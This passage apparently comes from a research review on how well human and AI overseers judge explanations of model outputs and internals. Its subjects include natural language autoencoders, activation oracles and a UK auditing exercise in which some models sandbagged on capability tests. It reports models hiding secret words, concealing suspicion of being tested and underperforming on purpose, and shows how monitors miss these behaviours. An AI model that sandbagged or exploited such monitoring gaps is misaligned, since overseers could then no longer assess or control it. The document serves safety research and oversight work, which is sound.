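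All of these results measure type 1 performance, which is how well people judged R1's answers. Participants also rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 7, but Palod and colleagues don't report those ratings, so it is unknown whether any of the explanations helped people recognize their own misjudgements.

### Prose added to feature attributions

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested prose that describes the output of an explanation tool. They trained a model to forecast a French household's weekly electricity use from its use in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. A standard method called SHAP divided each forecast into contributions from these features. For example, the time of year might add 24 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, then turned the numbers into a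 few bullet points for a lay reader.

The readers were the same two language models, not people, and were told to judge like someone with a limited background in machine learning. They made 2,730 judgements across five tasks and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5. Judges in both columns of the table had the features and SHAP values, and only the prose differed. The AUROC2 values are calculated from the published results at each confidence level.

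| Task | Accuracy without → with prose | Average confidence | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% → 39.2% | 3.81 → 3.92 | 0.49 → 0.52 |
| Same task, in the placebo experiment | 45.0% → 47.9% | 3.81 → 3.95 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
| Predict the effect of changing an input | 53.3% → 57.9% | 3.97 → 4.00 | 0.54 → 0.63 |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4% → 40.5% | 3.57 → 3.57 | 0.45 → 0.43 |
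| Recognize normal inputs as reliable | 95.0% → 98.3% | 3.98 → 3.99 | – |
| Recognize unusual inputs as unreliable | 30.0% → 15.0% | 3.82 → 3.89 | – |

In the fourth task, the prose accompanied only the examples, not the forecast the judges had to assess. None of the accuracy differences in the first four rows is statistically significant.

Lukassen and colleagues emphasize that average confidence on wrong answers in the first task rose from 3.46 among judges who saw only the features to 3.90 among judges who also saw the SHAP values, statistics on the model's past accuracy and the prose. Most of this rise came from the extra data, because confidence on wrong answers was 3.83 among judges who saw everything except the prose. The prose had a clearer effect in the placebo experiment, where it raised average confidence by 0.14 (p = .002).

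In the first task, however, confidence tracked accuracy significantly better in the full condition than when judges saw only the features (p = .008). With the features alone, AUROC2 was 0.35, which means that judges tended to be more confident when they were wrong. It rose to 0.49 with the extra data and 0.52 with the prose as well, but at those values confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

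The third task provides better evidence that prose can improve type 2 performance. Judges who had the prose were right 24% of the time at confidence 3, 63% at 4 and 71% at 5. Judges without it were right 41%, 56% and 56% of the time. Lukassen and colleagues tested this difference in two ways, and only one test was significant (p = .019 and p = .095).

### Unusual inputs

For the fifth task, the researchers replaced the household's recent electricity use with implausible values, far too low in cold weeks and far too high in warm ones. They ran the forecasting model and SHAP on these inputs and had the language models describe the results. The descriptions presented the implausible values as sensible. Judges then had to say whether each forecast was reliable. They flagged only 15% of the implausible inputs when they had the descriptions, compared with 30% without them.

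With the prose, the judges seem mainly to have become more willing to call any forecast reliable, rather than worse at telling unusual inputs from normal ones. They also raised fewer false alarms on normal inputs, 1.7% instead of 5%, and d′, a measure of how well they told the two kinds of input apart, was 1.09 with the prose and 1.12 without it. There were too few false alarms for an exact comparison. An employer could partly correct for such a shift by telling judges to flag an input on weaker suspicion, but this would not help if the judges had lost the ability to tell the inputs apart.

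The formula for false trust also applies here. Of the forecasts the judges called reliable, 42% had unusual inputs when there was no prose, and 46% did when there was prose.

Lukassen and colleagues point out that, on unusual inputs, the judges were more confident when they were wrong. This partly reflects a general tendency to be more confident when saying "reliable", like the tendency towards confident "yes" answers in the data Polyanskaya reanalysed. For an overseer, it is more useful to check whether the judges were more confident in correct "reliable" verdicts than in mistaken ones. AUROC2 for these verdicts was 0.51 without the prose and 0.52 with it, so the judges' confidence gave almost no indication of which approvals were mistaken.

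### What a placebo control can show

A placebo explanation has the form of a real one but no useful content. In the second task, Lukassen and colleagues used an actual description of a different week as the placebo. The difference between the placebo and no text estimates the effect of having any text, and the difference between the real explanation and the placebo estimates the effect of describing the right week.

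Average confidence was 3.81 with no text, 3.90 with the placebo and 3.95 with the real text. Accuracy was 45.0%, 45.8% and 47.9% respectively. The researchers attribute the rise in confidence to the presence of text rather than its content.

The data are consistent with this but don't establish it. The placebo's effect narrowly missed significance (p = .051), and the lack of a significant difference between the placebo and the real text (p = .12) doesn't show that the two are equal. The researchers did test whether accuracy was equal. They required a 95% probability that the difference was too small to matter, and obtained 43%.

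The judges' confidence ratings also differed in ways the averages don't show. With the real text, they gave a 4 in 224 of 240 cases. With the placebo, they gave more 3s, but also 15 ratings of 5. Only two of the 15 answers rated 5 were right.

Another difficulty is that the placebo texts also contained material that could raise readers' confidence. All the descriptions drew on the same statistics about the model's past accuracy, and the researchers had asked the writing models to explain how much confidence a reader could place in the forecast. One description ended, "You can reasonably trust the prediction; consider a ±25 kWh margin," but the forecast was about 33 kWh too low. A sentence like this is just as reassuring when it accompanies the wrong week. The real and placebo texts may therefore have raised confidence because both contained reassurance. A placebo of the same length without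 any reassurance could test this.

A placebo explanation may also contradict the case the reader is judging, for instance by mentioning a different forecast. Careful readers could notice this and become less confident, which would hide any increase in confidence from simply having a text to read. The same problem would arise with descriptions generated from activations if the placebo described a different activation.

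To tell whether a rise in confidence is justified, experimenters need to compare confidence on right and wrong answers in each condition, even if the placebo is perfect. In this experiment, average confidence with the real text was 3.95 for both right and wrong answers. With the placebo, it was 3.88 for right answers and 3.92 for wrong ones.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation computed only from a model's inputs and prediction can't improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who already has both. Prose that restates the data should not change this reasoner's confidence either. It may help real readers, who can't extract everything from the data, but if it does, their accuracy or type 2 performance should improve. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions that found no significant improvement from explanations.

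### Do explanations make people more confident?

Since the judges in *Quality Without Usefulness* were language models, evidence about people has to come from elsewhere. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. In one set of experiments, with 179 of these people, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how certain it sounded. The model had already chosen its answer before it wrote the explanation. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not go with better answers. (Wording that matched the model's own confidence did help people tell right answers from wrong ones.)

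People in that study gave credences about the model's answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked participants to predict a language model's answers and rate their confidence from 1 to 5, which is closer to an overseer's reading. Participants saw the model's answer to a question such as "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and predicted its answer to a variant, such as one about a sports car. Their predictions were more accurate when they could also read the model's explanation of its first answer, so an explanation in prose can be informative.

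In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people made a decision alone, then saw an AI's prediction, then read an explanation. The prediction raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but left their confidence about the same (3.66 and 3.61). The explanation raised their confidence to 3.81 without further improving their accuracy.

Other experiments found that explanations did not raise confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that confidence among about 200 people averaged 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, and 5.70 and 5.78 with two kinds of explanation. Confidence was already high without an explanation, so it had limited room to rise. People were slightly more confident when the AI's advice was correct.

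*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) also found no increase in confidence from explanations. Unusually, it also analyzed confidence and accuracy within each person, and found them clearly related (r = 0.48). The relationship was probably weaker for single answers, because the calculation used each person's average accuracy at each confidence level, which removes much of the randomness. Still, this is evidence that people can retain some insight into their own decisions when an AI helps them.

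Explanations in prose therefore raise confidence without much gain in accuracy in some settings, but not in all of them.

### Fluency as a sign of truth

One possible reason for the rise is that people treat text that is easy to read as more likely to be true. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment by Reber and Schwarz in which people read true and false statements in either black or yellow letters on a white background. They judged the yellow statements true at about the rate expected by chance. They judged the black ones, which were easier to read, true more often than that, whether or not they were. Familiar statements have a similar advantage, which researchers have replicated more than 50 times according to *Is it all about the feeling?*

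A language model can write as smoothly about a wrong answer as about a right one, so fluency may be a less reliable cue with models than with human speakers, who often stumble over things they don't understand. If fluency raises a reader's confidence by the same amount every time, it creates metacognitive bias but leaves AUROC2 unchanged. If it raises confidence more for some texts than for others, for reasons unrelated to accuracy, it adds noise and lowers AUROC2.

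Lukassen and colleagues offer this mechanism only as a hypothesis, and some of the evidence fits it poorly. R1's raw reasoning traces are long and repetitive, and people found them the least helpful of the explanations. Yet people who read them accepted 64.5% of answers, almost as many as those who read the polished one-sided explanations (66.0%). In experiments by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident, even though they take more effort to read.

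Readers may be responding to cues other than fluency. Palod and colleagues suggest that traces are persuasive because they resemble the steps a human expert would take. Steyvers and Peters think people without expertise in a subject may be especially susceptible to superficial features such as length. To find out how much fluency contributes, an experimenter would have to vary how easy a text is to read while keeping its claims and length the same.

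### Language models as overseers

Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be more susceptible than their AI judges, but they have no data on this. Their results are more direct evidence about AI systems that oversee other models, such as the auditing agent of Sheshadri and colleagues, than about people. They cover only two models, both long overtaken by newer ones, and 60 weeks of one household's electricity use. The two judges also differed greatly. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 55% of the unusual inputs without the prose and 29% with it, while GPT-4o flagged 5% without it and less than 1% with it.

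Language models can benefit from explanations in other tasks. When Hong and Roth used them as judges, explanations raised the share of correct predictions by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. Part of the gain may have come from judges declining to predict when they had no explanation. The explanations were also samples of the model's reasoning, whereas the prose about electricity mostly repeated numbers the judges already had.

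The confidence ratings are also limited, because the judges in *Quality Without Usefulness* chose 4 out of 5 for most of their answers, so their ratings could hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and Peters report that the probabilities a language model assigns to its possible answers usually do this better than the confidence it states in words. Anyone using an AI auditor could record both. They could also show it the same case in separate runs with a real explanation, with a placebo and with no text, since, unlike a person, it would not remember its earlier answers.

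## Written descriptions of activations and feature labels

When a tool describes a model's internals in words, the reader has nothing readable to check the description against, unlike the judges who read the prose about electricity use and could see the numbers it restated. Researchers have tested, on a small scale, how accurately people use short labels for sparse autoencoder features. For longer descriptions, they have mostly examined the text itself rather than how people use it, usually with another language model as the judge.

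### Labels for sparse autoencoder features

A label is a hypothesis about which texts activate a feature, so people can test it much as Borowski and colleagues tested feature visualizations. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three annotators labels for 50 features. For each feature, an annotator read the label and chose which of two short texts was more likely to activate the feature. One text activated it strongly, and the other had a similar meaning but did not activate it at all. An annotator who guessed would get 25 right on average.

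The labels came from five sources. The researchers used the default labels from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels written by language models. GPT-4o-mini wrote those labels, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote others. The last two sources were an activation oracle, which is a language model that reads the feature itself, and the researchers' own system, SAEExplainer.

| Source of the label | Average correct out of 50 | Accuracy | d′ |
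|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default | 31.00 | 62% | 0.43 |
| Activation oracle | 31.67 | 63% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | 37.33 | 75% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.67 | 81% | 1.26 |
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | 87% | 1.62 |

(The d′ values use the same formula as for the choice between two photographs.)

To train SAEExplainer, the researchers have it write six candidate labels for a feature, and a second model writes four texts to fit each label. They run these texts through the network and record how strongly the feature responds. They then train SAEExplainer to prefer the label whose texts produced the strongest response over a plausible label whose texts produced a weaker one. SAEExplainer's three-point lead over Claude's labels could be chance, but the gap between the best and worst labels is too large to be chance.

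A wrong label can look sensible, so an overseer who reads only the label may have no reason to doubt it. GPT-5 labeled one feature "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'", but a text written to fit that label did not activate the feature. The feature seems to respond to the word "Hates" in film titles.

He and colleagues did not record confidence. With the default Neuronpedia labels, an ideal rater at 62% accuracy would have an AUROC2 of only about 0.6. People could do better if they could recognize poor labels, but nobody has tested whether they can.

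### Five medical experts

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, tested feature labels with five medical experts. They trained a sparse autoencoder for a medical search engine, so its features describe whole questions and documents rather than a chatbot's activations. Each expert read 30 labels, each paired with a passage, and rated whether the passage would activate the feature, from 1 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely yes"). Half of the passages did. Averaging the five ratings gave an AUROC of 0.92 and classified 27 passages correctly. The three errors were all passages that did activate the feature.

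This result is impressive, but it comes from a favourable selection of features. The researchers drew the 30 features at random from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, out of more than 2,000. When a language model did a similar task on the full set, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.44 with the truth, compared with 0.81 for the experts. The selection and the averaging of five people's ratings probably each explain part of that difference.

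The AUROC of 0.92 is also a type 1 measure. It is the chance that a passage that activated its feature got a higher rating than one that didn't. The four-point scale combines an answer (1 or 2 for no, 3 or 4 for yes) with confidence in it (higher for 1 and 4 than for 2 and 3).

The published figures allow a rough separation of the two. Pairing each of the 15 activating passages with each of the 15 non-activating ones gives 225 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.92 means the ratings ordered about 207 of them correctly. The 12 activating passages that the experts recognized account for 180 of these (12 × 15), because there were no false alarms. The other 27 come from the 45 pairs of a missed passage and a correctly rejected one, so AUROC2 among the "no" verdicts was about 27/45, or 0.6.

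The experts were only slightly less firm about the passages they missed than about those they correctly rejected. But with three mistakes, the standard error is about 0.2, so they may have had good insight into their own mistakes or none. The calculation assumes that the verdicts came from the same averaged ratings, and describes the group rather than any one expert.

### Activation oracles

A feature label describes what a feature generally responds to. To learn about one moment in a conversation, an overseer can ask an activation oracle, which receives an activation and a question such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" and answers in words. Researchers train oracles on activations from conversations where they already know the answer. For example, they instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record an activation later in the conversation, and train the oracle to answer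 questions about how the model is behaving. They have to hope that the oracle also answers correctly when nobody knows the answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found two problems. Simple rewordings of a question, such as asking "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" instead of "Why did the assistant answer with this?", changed scores by around 10%. The oracles also made up answers with apparent confidence. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced an irrelevant theory about how memorable a brand name was. The researchers' simple training recipe may have made both problems worse.

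An oracle's answer can also come from the question rather than the activation. If an overseer asks whether a model took the user for a Russian speaker, "yes" may be a plausible answer whatever the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to claims that appear in unprompted descriptions. An overseer should probably do the same when reporting confidence in a claim.

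### How a natural language autoencoder learns

A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model, a describer and a reconstructor. The describer receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of a vector, with the activation h inserted in place of one word. It writes four or five short passages, which the reconstructor uses to produce ĥ, an estimate of the original activation.

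An untrained describer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start with a warm-up stage, in which they cut ordinary texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model must be "thinking about" at each point. The describer learns to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the lists. The describer thus first learns to write about a model's thinking by imitating another model's guesses, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

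In the main stage of training, the describer writes descriptions of new activations, and each description earns a reward:

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

The reward is the squared distance between the real and rebuilt activations, with a minus sign so that closer reconstructions score higher. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose h has just two, (0.6, 0.8). If one description leads the reconstructor to guess (0.8, 0.6), the reward is −(0.04 + 0.04), or −0.08. If another leads it to guess (1, 0), the reward is −(0.16 + 0.64), or −0.80. Training makes the describer more likely to write descriptions like the first, and the reconstructor learns to make closer guesses from the descriptions it receives. A penalty for drifting too far from the style of the warm-up keeps the text readable.

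### Why a close match allows false sentences

The reward applies to the description as a whole, so a sentence that the reconstructor does not use does not lower the reward, whether it is true or false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to complete as a rhyming couplet. The description of the activation at the end of the line correctly identified "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. It also included the header "Foolish poetry!" and the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", neither of which appeared in the text.

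The describer can even be rewarded for a false sentence. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The name still helps the reconstructor because it indicates that the subject is Korean history. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting false claims related to the subject harmed the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones.

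Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on specific claims, using a natural language autoencoder that Anthropic had released for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. Its reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, the score stayed high when Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions and fell sharply when he hid their content words, so it seems to depend on the gist of a description.

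*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) explains the problem as a difference between two games. In the first, used for training, the describer sends a message and the reconstructor tries to rebuild one target from it. In the second, an overseer has to choose between competing accounts of the same activation. Training never rewards a description for ruling out any of those accounts.

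Denamganaï tested this with the reconstructor in the overseer's place. For 40 conversations, the reconstructor compared the description of an activation with descriptions from other conversations, and the right description gave the closer match in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then changed a single claim in a description to one that did not fit the conversation. The original gave the closer match only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points (n = 35), which is barely distinguishable from guessing.

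The reconstructor had an advantage over any human reader, because the test compared its guess with the real activation. However, Denamganaï assumes that the original descriptions were true. If the claim he changed was already false, neither version should have scored better, which would move the result towards 50%.

Another worry is that the two copies might develop a private code, in which words mean something to the reconstructor that they don't mean to a person. This happened in all five of Dingeto's standard training runs on artificial texts with known facts. There is little sign of it in the larger systems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that translating descriptions into French hardly affected the reconstruction, and Denamganaï found that rewording them had only a small effect. People can therefore read the sentences in their ordinary sense, but they can't assume that each one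 is true.

### How often the claims lack support

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked descriptions against the texts that produced the activations. A language model split each description into separate claims and labelled each as supported by the text, contradicted by it or unsupported. In four systems that Anthropic released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims were contradicted or unsupported. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three wrong names.

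The judge saw only the text, so it would count a correct report of a model's unspoken suspicion as unsupported, and probably a prediction about the next sentence too. These figures therefore do not mean that 76% to 93% of what the descriptions contain about a model's thoughts is false.

The descriptions also contained a lot of correct information. Another language model, shown only a description, picked the text's real continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Much of the correct information is general, and the specific details are often invented.

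It is unclear whether more training makes this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat in their Claude systems. Lek and colleagues trained three open models in the same way and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Their strongest evidence is that an index combining unsupported claims with writing defects had correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 with reconstruction quality. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing quality declined, so the two studies disagree less than those correlations suggest.

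Whichever result holds more generally, an overseer can't tell from a reconstruction score how many of a description's details are real. Lek and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Turner in which systems with different starting points reached similar reconstruction scores, but some produced more plausible descriptions than others.

### Identification, explanation and independent checks

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a false description can still identify an activation, just as the nickname "Tiny" can pick out the tallest person in a room. It contrasts this with tests that intervene in the model. When researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, their analysis suggested that the model first represented Texas and then answered "Austin". They replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, and the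 model answered "Sacramento". If their account had been wrong, this test would probably have shown it. A reconstruction score offers no comparable check, because it uses the description itself to rebuild the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that nothing in training forces the descriptions to be faithful, so they try to corroborate them. In the couplet example, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time.

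That test might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, but another of their experiments rules this out. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalized and changed the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers more often. They interpret this as evidence that the descriptions captured the model's belief about the reward.

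*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker interpretation, in which the edit may act like a new instruction saying that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that the state affects the choice, but not that the state is a belief. The effect was also fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through the public version of the model.

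A case from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a check can support one reading and leave another open. The model had to solve a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that result. They also referred to deception, but only at the word where the model gave its answer.

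The researchers then used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The graphs confirmed that the model had calculated an answer in advance and relied on it more than on the tool. The researchers did not use the graphs to test the references to deception. They concluded from where these references appeared that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive anyone. An overseer has good reason to be confident that the model calculated 491 in advance, but should be much less sure of its motive.

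Independent checks are the best available response to invented claims, but each check supports only the claim it tests. The successful "mouse" experiment is not evidence for "Wearing my white jacket", which came from the same description. A few successful case studies also can't show how often hypotheses from these descriptions are wrong.

### Proposed remedies

Lek and colleagues changed what training rewards. An ordinary reconstructor makes a single guess, which at best is close to the average of all the activations that fit the description, and a true statement can leave that average unchanged. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the best guess does not improve and the description earns no extra reward.

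The Flow-NLA method gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation along with the description and has it remove the blur. If the blurred copy leaves open whether the activation points right or up, the word "horizontal" shows that it points right, so the description gets more credit. The method repeats this at many levels of blur and adds up the results.

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, ordinary training | With Flow-NLA |
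|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions about the text. This is a real improvement, but most claims still lack support. Flow-NLA rewards any wording that helps recover the activation, without checking whether it is true.

Dingeto proposes training the model under study so that people can check some claims separately. During training, simple classifiers try to read chosen facts from the model's activations, and their errors count against the model:

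total loss = language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss

The weight w sets how much the classifiers matter. The model then learns to store the chosen facts in a form that a simple probe can read. Afterwards, an overseer can train a new probe and compare its output with the written description.

Dingeto tested this on Pythia-160M, a very small language model, using facts about which of certain words appeared in a text. The new probe scored a true claim higher than a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% for a model without the extra training. When Dingeto edited descriptions to include false claims that still produced good reconstructions, these rates were 95% and 51%. The extra training had little measurable effect on the model's ability to predict text.

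The written descriptions remained unreliable, stating the chosen facts correctly less than half the time, so the gain comes from checking them against a probe. Relying on a probe also limits the method to facts that somebody chose in advance and could label during training. For example, a developer can label whether a word appeared in a text, but not whether a model privately suspected it was being tested.

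### Cues for telling true claims from invented ones

Until such methods mature, readers have to judge individual sentences themselves. The high rate of unsupported claims is one reason to be less confident. Suppose that 24% of claims about a text are true, and a reader assigns each one an 80% probability of being true. Their Brier score is 0.50, twice as bad as the 0.25 they would get by assigning 50% to each. Assigning 24% would lower the score to 0.18, but the reader would then be in Anna's position, well calibrated and unable to tell which claims are false. To do better, they need cues that differ between true and false claims.

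Fraser-Taliente and colleagues based their finding about repeated claims on the last ten words or word fragments of each text. Repetition also helped with the model that answered in Russian. Across five conversations in which it switched language, references to the language it was about to use persisted throughout, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

However, neighbouring descriptions are not independent evidence, because the same describer writes them all from similar activations, and one of its biases could produce the same false claim many times. Examining more descriptions also raises the chance of a false alarm. To measure suspicion of being tested, the researchers sampled 50 descriptions from each conversation and counted the conversation if any of them showed signs of suspicion. If one description in 1,000 did so by mistake, and the mistakes were independent,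 this rule would wrongly flag about 5% of conversations. An overseer should be much less confident in a sign that appears in only one of 50 descriptions than in a theme that recurs.

Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about names, which suggests caution about quotations and other fine details. But the safest claims are the least informative to an overseer. Denamganaï points out that "the model is processing text" is true of every activation. This advantage of broad claims also does not carry over to feature labels, because a broad label can be too vague to predict what activates the feature. Neuronpedia labelled one feature as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", but a text that fitted the label failed to activate it. A text based on SAEExplainer's much narrower label, about the programming language Dart, activated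 it strongly.

Anthropic considers invented details about a text easy to catch, because the reader can check them against the text. This check is a good way to discard false claims about the conversation, but it helps less with claims about a model's unspoken thoughts, which are the main reason to read its activations. False claims are also usually related to the context, so fitting the conversation is weak evidence that a claim is true.

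A reader can delete a claim from a description and see whether the reconstructor's output gets worse. On average, deleting a true claim makes it worse than deleting a false one does, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found too much noise for this to be more than a weak check on any single claim. The 60.2% in Denamganaï's experiment also supports this.

The evidence for these cues comes from claims about the text, which researchers could check. Nobody knows whether the cues work as well for claims about what a model believes or intends.

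*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the researchers knew what each model was concealing. They used models trained with other researchers' methods to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They gave the models identical prompts that contained none of these words, and used describers trained on the original models. The descriptions contained the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Because the text was the same each time, the describer must have got the word from the activation.

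These rates also show that a description that mentions a word is much stronger evidence than one that omits it. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that the secret word is "moon". At the least favourable rates, 12% and 2.8%, a description that contains "moon" raises this to 81%, while one that doesn't lowers it only to 48%. Further descriptions without the word would lower it more, but not as much as the same number of independent observations would.

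Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar gap in the blackmail test. Even when Claude wrote that it suspected the scenario was a test, the suspicion did not appear in descriptions of the neighbouring words. An overseer who finds no sign of suspicion in a handful of descriptions should therefore not be very sure that Claude had none.

A search found no studies that recorded people's confidence in these descriptions. In the closest study, two of the researchers read 186 descriptions and judged whether each one indicated that Claude suspected it was being tested. They agreed with an automatic grader 97% of the time, but they did not have to judge whether Claude really suspected this or state how sure they were.

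## Expert auditors who stated their credences: the UK sandbagging exercise

Experts rarely put a number on their confidence about a model's hidden behaviour when someone else knows the answer. One team did in an exercise that the UK AI Security Institute published in December 2025 with Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research organisation. The team had to work out which of five models were sandbagging, or hiding their ability during tests. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs, so they might release a sandbagging model with too few safeguards.

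The auditors gave credences about whole models, and only one of their methods, the probe, used the models' internals. Their credences therefore show how well people with an interpretability tool judged models overall, not how sure they were of each reading.

### The exercise

An opposing team supplied the five models and chose the tests, which covered reasoning puzzles, programming, hacking challenges, science questions and tic-tac-toe. Two of the models sandbagged on at least one test, and three were benign. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of auditors as three or four, but its list of contributions names five.

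In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts of the tests, vary the prompts and train probes. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train a model on examples of correct answers to see how much its scores rose. They got no feedback on their performance between the phases.

Anthropic had earlier asked four teams to investigate a model with a hidden objective, but that exercise included no benign models, so no team could wrongly flag one. The UK exercise did include benign models, and its auditors made both kinds of error, flagging benign models as sandbagging and missing models that were sandbagging.

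| Model | Truth | Credence in sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |

If a credence above 50% counts as a verdict of sandbagging, the auditors were right about one model in the first phase and two in the second.

### Scoring the credences

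The Brier score, the average squared gap between credence and truth, is easy to check by hand:

First phase: (0.92² + 0.91² + 0.95² + 0.75² + 0.07²) / 5 = 0.63

Second phase: (0.92² + 0.49² + 0.95² + 0.04² + 0.51²) / 5 = 0.45

Someone who said 50% for every model without examining any of them would have scored 0.25, which is better than the auditors scored in either phase.

An earlier practice round used five different models and an opposing team that made only a token effort. A team of three, only one of whom was also an auditor in the main exercise, gave credences in sandbagging of 91% and 49% for the two sandbagging models and 15%, 15% and 30% for the three benign ones. The table below compares all three sets of verdicts, treating a 25% credence in sandbagging as a verdict of "benign" with 75% confidence.

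| | Right verdicts | Average confidence | Brier score | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice round | 4 of 5 | 76% | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| First phase | 1 of 5 | 89% | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Second phase | 2 of 5 | 77% | 0.45 | 0.58 |

The auditors in the first phase were more confident than the practice team, although they were right far less often. If they had recognized how hard their models were to judge, they should have been less confident.

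The AUROC2 of 0.75 for the first phase is weak evidence that the auditors still had some idea which verdicts were wrong, because it depends entirely on where one number ranks among five. The only right verdict, on Oak, had 93% confidence. The wrong ones had 95%, 92%, 91% and 75%, so the right verdict ranked above three of the four. If the auditors had given Oak 96%, AUROC2 would have been 1, and if they had given it 90%, AUROC2 would have been 0.25. Even if their confidence had been unrelated to accuracy, they would have reached 0.75 or more 40% of the time. The perfect score in the practice round also depends on a single verdict, the only wrong one. M-ratio can't be used for the first phase either, because the auditors accused all three benign models, which leaves d′ without a finite value.

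They also gave credences for individual tests, such as 90% that Yew was sandbagging on the science questions. Each phase has 20 of these, leaving out one case in which a model sandbagged only slightly. In the first phase, ten of the 20 implied verdicts were right and AUROC2 was 0.37, so the auditors tended to be more confident when they were wrong. They often gave about 90% to mistaken accusations but only 80% to correct verdicts of "benign". In the second phase, 11 were right and AUROC2 was 0.71. The auditors had become less sure of several mistaken accusations and had replaced three wrong verdicts on Cedar with confident right ones. These values are more robust than the ones for whole models, but the 20 judgements concern only five models and are far from independent.

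The auditors' one correct verdict in the first phase, that Oak was sandbagging, is less impressive given their credences for individual tests. They gave 75% to sandbagging on the hacking challenges, the only tests where Oak sandbagged, but 92% to sandbagging on the reasoning puzzles, where it did not. Their 93% overall confidence seems to have come mostly from the reasoning puzzles.

### The only model fit to deploy

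In their report on the first phase, the auditors wrote that they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar was one of the two sandbagging models and sandbagged on more tests than Oak did.

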